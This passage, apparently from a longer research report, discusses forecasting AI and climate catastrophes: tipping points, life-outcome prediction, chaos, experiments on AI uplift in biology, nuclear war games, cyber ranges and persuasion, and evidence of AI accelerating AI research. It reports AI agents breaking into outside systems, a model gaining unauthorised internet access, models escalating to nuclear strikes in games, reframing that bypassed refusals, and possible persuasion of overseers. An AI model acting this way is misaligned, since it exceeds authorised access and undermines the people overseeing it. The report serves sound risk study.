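The rate *k* measures how quickly the system returns to equilibrium after a shock. If the strength of the shocks stays constant, the variance of *x* is proportional to 1/*k*, and the correlation between two measurements a time *τ* apart is e^(−*kτ*). As *k* falls towards zero, the fluctuations get larger and successive years become more strongly correlated. For instance, if *k* drops from 1 to 0.25 a year, the variance quadruples and the correlation from one year to the next rises from 0.37 to 0.78.

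*Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) notes that theory predicts this slowing before most thresholds at which a stable state disappears. In one of the paper's tests on ancient climates, sediments from the tropical Pacific gave an excellent prediction of the end of "greenhouse" Earth, when the climate tipped into a much colder state about 34 million years ago. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew that a transition had followed. A fair test would also include long records in which no transition occurred.

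To estimate a date from a warning sign, researchers have to assume how *k* will keep falling. They usually assume that a stable state and an unstable one approach each other, merge and vanish (a saddle-node bifurcation). If the pressure on the system also rises steadily, *k*² falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point.

Suppose *k* was exactly 1 fifty years ago and is measured at 0.8 now. The line reaches zero in 89 years. If the true value now is 0.7, the system tips in 48 years, and if it is 0.9, the system tips in 213 years. An error of 0.1 in one measurement can therefore move the date by more than a century, even if the assumptions behind the line are right.

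The best-known attempt to date a tipping point this way concerns the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. Direct measurements of the circulation cover only about two decades, so Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) used sea-surface temperatures recorded south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095.

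In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) examined three sources of uncertainty in this kind of estimate: the assumptions needed to extrapolate, whether a single temperature series represents the whole current, and the quality of the old records. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and researchers later filled the gaps statistically. Both the changing coverage and the gap-filling can alter the variance and correlation meant to reveal a loss of stability. When Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the extrapolation with different datasets and stand-ins for the current, the estimated tipping date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

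That range shows how little we can infer from the historical record about the date of a collapse, even assuming that a threshold exists and that the current is heading for it. It does not make a collapse this century unlikely. More careful measurement would narrow the range somewhat, but it cannot fill gaps in ocean data from as far back as 1880.

Some systems tip without warning. A large enough random shock can push a system over a threshold while *k* is still high. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) adds that a system can also tip when conditions change too fast for it to keep up, even if its stable state never disappears. The paper also questions whether the collapses in climate simulations are true switches between two stable states or only temporary responses.

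*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that threshold-like responses to small changes were rarely detectable in a large analysis of field data from ecosystems. It suggests that species may adapt and so make the change gradual. Machine learning can find tipping points in artificial data, but researchers have scarcely tried it on real data, according to *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025).

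*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes how a transition in one part of the climate can set off others. For example, a dying rainforest would release carbon, and the extra warming would push the ice sheets closer to their own tipping points. This resembles Kasirzadeh's account of many small AI harms building up to a collapse, but climate scientists have 150 years of imperfect temperature records, and AI researchers have no comparable record.

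### A test on human lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions about people as cleanly as weather forecasts are tested, which is rare. It used a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth, with interviews about their health, schooling, parents and homes. The organisers gave researchers the data from birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken job training. They then scored the predictions against outcomes they had withheld for some of the families.

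Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that 160 teams took part. Some chose a few variables based on theory, and others gave thousands of variables to machine-learning programs. The organisers also made a simple benchmark from four variables, including the mother's education and a related measure from when the child was nine.

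The score was the share of the variation that a model predicted, where zero is no better than guessing the average for everybody and one is perfect. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than the benchmark. This kind of score is more informative than the percentage of correct predictions when an outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the eviction rate in the training data as 6 per cent, so a model that predicted "no eviction" every time would be right about 94 per cent of the time without identifying any evictions.

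Some families' outcomes were hard for every team to predict, and the choice of technique made little difference. This suggests that missing information or later events limited the predictions more than poor statistics did. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in depth to look for reasons, and they think the causes they found may apply broadly.

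This doesn't show that lives are chaotic, which would require following pairs of nearly identical lives and finding that they diverged exponentially. Even if lives weren't chaotic, a survey that left out the teacher who took an interest in a child would give equally bad predictions. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects a rich dataset to yield dates for rare social events. Anyone forecasting the first AI catastrophe lacks the thousands of similar cases and the objective score that these researchers had.

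### Does the analogy with history hold?

No one has measured an error-growth rate for world history, so there is no *L* to put in the horizon formula. Lorenz named two ways to measure one. The first is to run a good model twice from almost the same starting state, but nobody has a good enough model of civilisation. The second is to wait until two almost identical states occur naturally and see how they diverge, but history has not repeated itself closely enough.

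His proof does not apply to civilisation either, because it covers systems that stay within fixed bounds and so must eventually come close to a state they have been in before. There is no obvious reason to expect this of a civilisation that keeps inventing things. Inventions also add new variables, such as those for computer chips, which no description of the world in 1900 needed.

Growth can look like chaos if only the absolute error is measured. If two estimates of an economy differ by 1 per cent and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the gap in money is about 4.4 times as large after 50 years. But the gap is still 1 per cent, and the estimates differ by only about four months on when the economy will reach any given size.

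Averages may remain predictable even in a chaotic system. We can predict that January 2031 will be colder than July in Oslo, even though we cannot predict whether it will rain there on a particular day that January. Lorenz (1975) also distinguished predicting the climate of a given century from predicting how the climate would change if carbon dioxide doubled. The second prediction does not require knowing when, or whether, the doubling will happen. Someone could similarly ask how much the risk of nuclear war would rise if AI halved the time leaders have to decide, without predicting when the technology will arrive or when a war will start.

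Averages are less helpful for a catastrophe that can happen only once, and the averages themselves can change. Lorenz warned that all standard weather observations come from a warm period between ice ages, so relations found in them may fail in a glacial climate. Similarly, the record of nuclear peace since 1945 mostly predates capable AI, so it may be a poor guide to the risk of nuclear war once such AI exists.

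As with linked risks, coupling physical systems can make them harder or easier to predict. A single swinging pendulum is easy to predict, but hanging a second one from its end produces chaos at large swings. On the other hand, Louis Pecora and Thomas Carroll showed in 1990 that two chaotic systems can synchronise if one drives the other in the right way. A simple case is a pair of identical systems in which each pulls the other towards its own state with strength *c*. A small difference *d* between them then follows

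d*d*/d*t* = (*L* − 2*c*) *d*

and dies away if *c* is more than half of *L*. An observer of one system can then tell what the other is doing, although the pair's shared future is still chaotic. There is even a case for the atmosphere itself in *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), where calculations for a simplified two-dimensional fluid suggest that interaction among very many parts can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

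### What "chaotic" can mean for a civilisation

Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, uses pinball to show that chaos limits even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 244 million (5¹²) and is as large as the bumper. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses limits of this kind to question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded.

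It is harder to tell how far chaos limits prediction for people than for pinballs. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic dynamics at every scale from molecules to societies. It rejects the strong claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in general, because people do predict some of it long in advance. For example, we can predict that most commuters will go to work next Tuesday.

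The main reply to Heninger is that an agent doesn't need to predict what it can control. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it and avoids the more chaotic parts of the table. Another, on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, objects that a calculation about a table with no player doesn't show how well anyone can play. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos sets limits but denies that they would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. These replies seem right about skill, but the forecasting result still holds for observers who can't control the system, including most people who try to predict when an AI crisis will come.

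Control can also make timing easier to predict. A pinball player who traps the ball on a flipper removes the uncertainty that had built up and starts again from a known position. Similarly, if governments agreed on a verified pause in AI development, outsiders could for a while predict the pace of AI better than they can now.

Civilisation contains chaotic parts, and some of its crises may depend on very small events. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one officer's mood aboard a submarine could have mattered. If so, better intelligence about the world in 1960 would not have let anyone predict the date of a nuclear war, though it might have improved an estimate of the odds. This does not justify assigning civilisation a predictability horizon of ten years, or of any other length, or treating every failed forecast as a sign of chaos. The disputes over AI timelines are mostly about uncertain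 parameters and models, and measurements of AI development could reduce both kinds of uncertainty.

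## Experiments on whether AI raises biological, nuclear and cyber risk

To model how risks interact, researchers need estimates of each danger with and without AI, and experiments can measure parts of the difference. Researchers have tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology, how language models (the systems behind chatbots) behave in simulated nuclear crises, whether they can take over a computer network, and how well they change people's minds. Each experiment covers one step, usually an early one, on a possible path to catastrophe.

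### Beginners in a biology laboratory

AI models do very well on written biology tests. METR (2026) reports that early in 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't show that a beginner could do laboratory work with the model's help, because that work also takes practical skill.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.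 The virus was of a type not known to cause disease.

Four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of those without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The AI group did better on other measures in the trial. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It still makes a fivefold effect unlikely for the AI models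 and users in the trial.

The trial turned out to be too small because fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had planned for (about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group). They calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. By a standard approximation, an 80 per cent chance would require about 300 people in each group.

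The effect of AI is much clearer on biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also taken four of the tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models had safeguards, but about 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with potentially harmful uses.

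The gap between the computer and the laboratory may exist because text can't teach people manual skills. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Inaccurate advice is another possible explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

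If manual skill was the main obstacle, better advice from newer models won't help much, but if the main obstacle was bad advice, the 2026 models could help a lot. The transcripts can't show which it was, because someone who got the right advice might still have failed at the lab work. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The existing trial doesn't show whether these models help beginners, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial as a worst-case estimate.

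Even the participants who finished were far from able to cause a pandemic. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested the steps separately. An attacker would also need a dangerous pathogen and a way to avoid getting caught. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* took some of these obstacles into account. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

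### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a nuclear-level action with a more severe one.

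At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever made a concession, although eight of the available actions, including surrender, were concessions. Nuclear threats and strikes did little to restrain the other side, which de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

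GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is relevant to the worry that military AI will leave leaders less time to decide. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

The rules of the game rewarded escalation, which partly explains the 95 per cent figure. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a side with a large enough lead won outright. But the rules don't fully explain the figure, because GPT-5.2 held back under the same rules when it had no deadline, and lost to every other model it played.

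A more basic objection is that nothing real is at stake in a war game, and a model may treat it as fiction. Human players face no real stakes either, so a good test would compare people and models in the same game. Payne had no human players, but he cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had also seen several models escalate in simpler conflicts. Both studies used older models, and Lamparth's models were very sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

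Wording still affects how newer models respond. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models play a game in which only one country has nuclear weapons and wins by launching them. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in conversation is therefore a poor guide to its moves in a simulation, and by the same reasoning those moves are a poor guide to what it would advise a real government.

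Language models could raise nuclear risk if officials in a hurry rely on their advice. This danger is more realistic than models making nuclear decisions themselves, which Payne points out nobody proposes. To test it, researchers could run the same simulated crisis with several teams of officials, give only some of them an AI adviser, and compare which teams escalate. Even this would not test the race loop, in which governments go to war because they fear a rival's AI.

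### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and measures how far AI models can get in attacking them. One range represents a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

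In May 2026, The Decoder reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts, double the rate of a month earlier. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time by chance. Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, gives better evidence of progress. It reports that the newer version also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

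The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The UK AI Security Institute therefore judged from the first test only that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has access to the network. But the test may understate what the model can do, because the model's results were still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing power.

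Defenders could make an attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of noticing the attacker and removing it at each of the 32 steps. An attacker that would otherwise succeed 60 per cent of the time would then succeed only about 12 per cent. But software can attack many targets cheaply. If the same attacker tried ten such companies, it would still have about a 70 per cent chance of taking over at least one.

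Taking over a company's network is also far from a global catastrophe. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. The attackers would have to break into many different systems and keep them down while engineers tried to restore them. None of these tests measures whether a model could do that.

### Persuasion

AI could also make societies more fragile by weakening their institutions, possibly through persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), nearly 7,000 people chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

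The AI models shifted opinion more than every group of people they competed against. They beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but their results did not improve significantly.

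The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally its replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Under those limits it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. This is probably the most worrying result for institutions, because it suggests that someone could persuade people with a large volume of false claims.

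In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

But most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage, but people may talk to AI every day, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

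The participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger, which few people would do in ordinary life. Changing someone's mind about a policy doesn't weaken an institution, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasive AI could leave people better informed if its claims were accurate. The experiments did not measure loss of trust in public authorities, which would be more dangerous.

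An AI system could cause a disaster more directly by persuading the people who oversee it to approve something dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. Trained overseers who know they are dealing with an AI might be harder to persuade than members of the public who don't know that they are.

### From single links to total risk

The four kinds of experiment differ most in what they compare AI with.

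| Experiment | Comparison | Main conditions held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology trial | Beginners with the internet only | Mid-2025 models; materials supplied |
| Nuclear games | Other models, but no people | Rules that reward escalation |
| Cyber ranges | Earlier models and an estimate of human working time | No defenders |
| Persuasion | Human persuaders and a neutral chat | One text conversation with a stranger |

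Only the biology and persuasion experiments estimate what AI adds, because they also measured what happens without it. The cyber range tests measure AI's ability to carry out attacks, and how much danger that adds depends on how many skilled human attackers already exist. The nuclear games measure how models behave under one set of rules, with no human baseline, so they are the weakest evidence of the four about added risk. The persuasion results are the most precise but the least directly related to a catastrophe.

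Even a well-measured effect on one link can change the total risk little. Suppose beginners account for a tenth of the risk of a deliberate pandemic, and AI makes each of them 1.42 times as likely to succeed. The total risk then rises by about 4 per cent. It would rise further if AI also led more people to try or helped trained biologists, but the trial could not measure either effect.

None of the experiments follows a whole feedback loop. The nuclear games come closest, since each side's escalation affects what the other does next, but events in a game don't change how fast anyone builds AI. The experiments also leave out how society would respond. Governments might tighten controls on laboratory supplies after a scare, or companies might use AI to repair their networks before anyone attacked them. These responses could make the real effects smaller than the measured ones, or come too late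 to matter.

These experiments also can't be used to predict when a catastrophe might happen. In the corrected version of Shovelain and Turchin's model, where the hazard grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, multiplying the hazard once by 1.42 brings the median date forward by only about eight months. The growth rate matters far more, and researchers would have to repeat the same test on several generations of models to estimate it. The cyber ranges come closest to this, but two results a month apart are too few to establish a trend. The Decoder also reports that the newest models are too capable for the institute's tests, and that they depart so sharply from earlier trends that it is uncertain whether reliable forecasts are still possible.

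## Observations of AI development in 2025 and 2026: acceleration and restraint

AI 2027 extrapolated the time horizon, which METR has measured for models going back to 2019, usually at a 50 per cent success rate. According to estimates METR (2026) published in January, the horizon rose from about four minutes of human work for the original GPT-4 in 2023 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

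If AI is speeding up AI research, each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the last. METR's doubling time does get shorter when the trend line starts later. The last column below shows how long each trend would take to complete the seven or so doublings from 16 hours (roughly the longest horizon METR can measure) to 2,000 hours (about one person's working year).

| First year of the trend | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
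|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years |

Projected from spring 2026, the horizon would reach a working year around the start of 2030, in late 2028, or around the end of 2027.

The choice of tasks also affects the date. METR had just added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would lengthen the extrapolation from 1.7 years to 2.1. The change of tasks alone lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. Individual estimates are also rough. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or about two doublings, which is six months of progress on the fastest trend.

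Even if the acceleration is real, AI's help with research probably didn't start it. The faster trend begins in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers as late as February 2025. A better training method could also have caused the acceleration. Around that time, developers were starting to use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, much more heavily.

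The horizon became hard to measure just as AI's help with research became substantial. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Locating that point requires tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, a few faulty tasks or bad time estimates can change the measured horizon a lot.

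Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

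A 2,000-hour horizon would also be less impressive than it sounds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work, and AI agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The time horizon measures what AI can do, but the feedback loop depends on whether AI makes its developers faster. Most of the evidence on that comes from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck. METR researcher Thomas Kwa has argued that producing much more code does not necessarily speed up research proportionally, though some of his colleagues disagree.

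In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It also found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which seems to conflict with the first finding. Both findings are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work.

The figures are compatible because one measures a share of the work and the other measures speed. If Claude's 26 per cent had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the work as a whole would have gone only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's share still takes time and people have to check it.

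METR (2026), an outside organisation, had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and examining internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence so far that AI research has sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

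The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

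The estimate also depends on which models an analyst can see. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* traces how it rose within about six weeks. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Including unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. This probably explains much of the difference between Anthropic's September finding and METR's in November, and an interval that includes 2 is consistent with both.

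METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, but calls that figure very uncertain. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the old pace. If AI's share were exactly 80 per cent, AI would have added between 0.24 and 1.6 times the old pace, nearly a sevenfold range.

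Employees' impressions don't narrow this range much. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers easily checked tasks. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

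### Faster progress and a stronger loop

An acceleration caused by AI doesn't have to continue. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace. If the pace stays there, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace, but if it keeps doubling every year, they will bring nearly nine. METR's figures don't show which will happen. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) warns in its subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

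Tom Davidson, whose earlier work Cunningham and colleagues built on, divides the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the first link much stronger than he had thought, but is less sure about the second. A doubled pace is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop any large speed-up, but the shortage could still matter later. He also thinks some recent progress came from AI research becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which would make the third link look somewhat stronger. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but has raised his probability of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

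METR saw no major bottleneck that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

Even people with inside information disagree about whether the acceleration has passed an agreed threshold. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress that is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that AI has plausibly caused. In the autumn, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks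 from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Accidents, pauses and an accord

Events in summer 2026 give some evidence for the restraint loop. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

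By then, researchers in the industry were calling for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did the same in an essay on 12 September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept to what testers authorised it to do.

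Governments responded too. On 25 September, the United States announced an agreement with China to hold a dialogue about AI and create a channel for reporting incidents. Four days later, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force.

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest evidence for a link between accidents and restraint, because the company acted within weeks and gave the incidents as its reason. The governments' motives are less clear, since they could have started talking about AI simply because it had become important. The first pause didn't prevent the September incident, and although it may have prevented others, nobody can know how many.

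At the end of November, Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The delay is therefore weaker evidence for the restraint loop than OpenAI's pauses, although the summer's accidents had increased the pressure to slow down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

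Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. This would directly lengthen the generation time. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training roughly six weeks apart. If each had depended entirely on the one before, a two-week wait would have added about a third to that interval. Researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, so the actual delay would be smaller.

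A fixed wait would also set a minimum generation time and so rule out a mathematical singularity, but a 14-day minimum would still allow 26 generations a year. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same assumptions, this wait would make a six-week cycle roughly two and a half to three times as long.

Tech Trenches doubts that the restraint amounts to much. Outsiders never saw the original training date and can't check when training begins, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic also kept releasing commercial products during the autumn. But Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because it had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal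 risk. Nobody has shown how much the delay slowed progress, and Anthropic may have used the time to improve existing models.

### Pressure from competitors

Competition had already weakened Anthropic's commitment to restraint before the summer's accidents. In February 2026, the company dropped its original pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes a pause least likely when rivals are close together, which is when they have the most reason to skimp on safety. In November, Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under a strict reading of "significant lead", the company might therefore hardly ever have occasion to pause.

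His company did delay training that same month, despite the rivalry. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. These examples suggest that a company will accept short delays for safety in a close race, but they are weak evidence about whether it would accept a long one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives competition with authoritarian states as one reason not to stop AI development altogether. He also admits a tension in his company's strategy. Being ahead helps Anthropic persuade other companies to adopt its safety practices, but it also accelerates the field.

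Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead concludes from America's short lead over China that AI research should pause as soon as possible. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead would allow. The pause would partly serve to show China that the United States is serious, and he wants the two countries to then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

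The US government has refused to slow down. Trump rejected the September call and said that America was not going to put on the brakes. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejected it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Trump's administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. Fear of China may be part of the reason, but a government could also refuse because it wanted economic growth or disliked regulation. A race loop would also require China to speed up in response to the United States. The dialogue agreed in September shows that the two governments could cooperate a little, but not whether China was racing.

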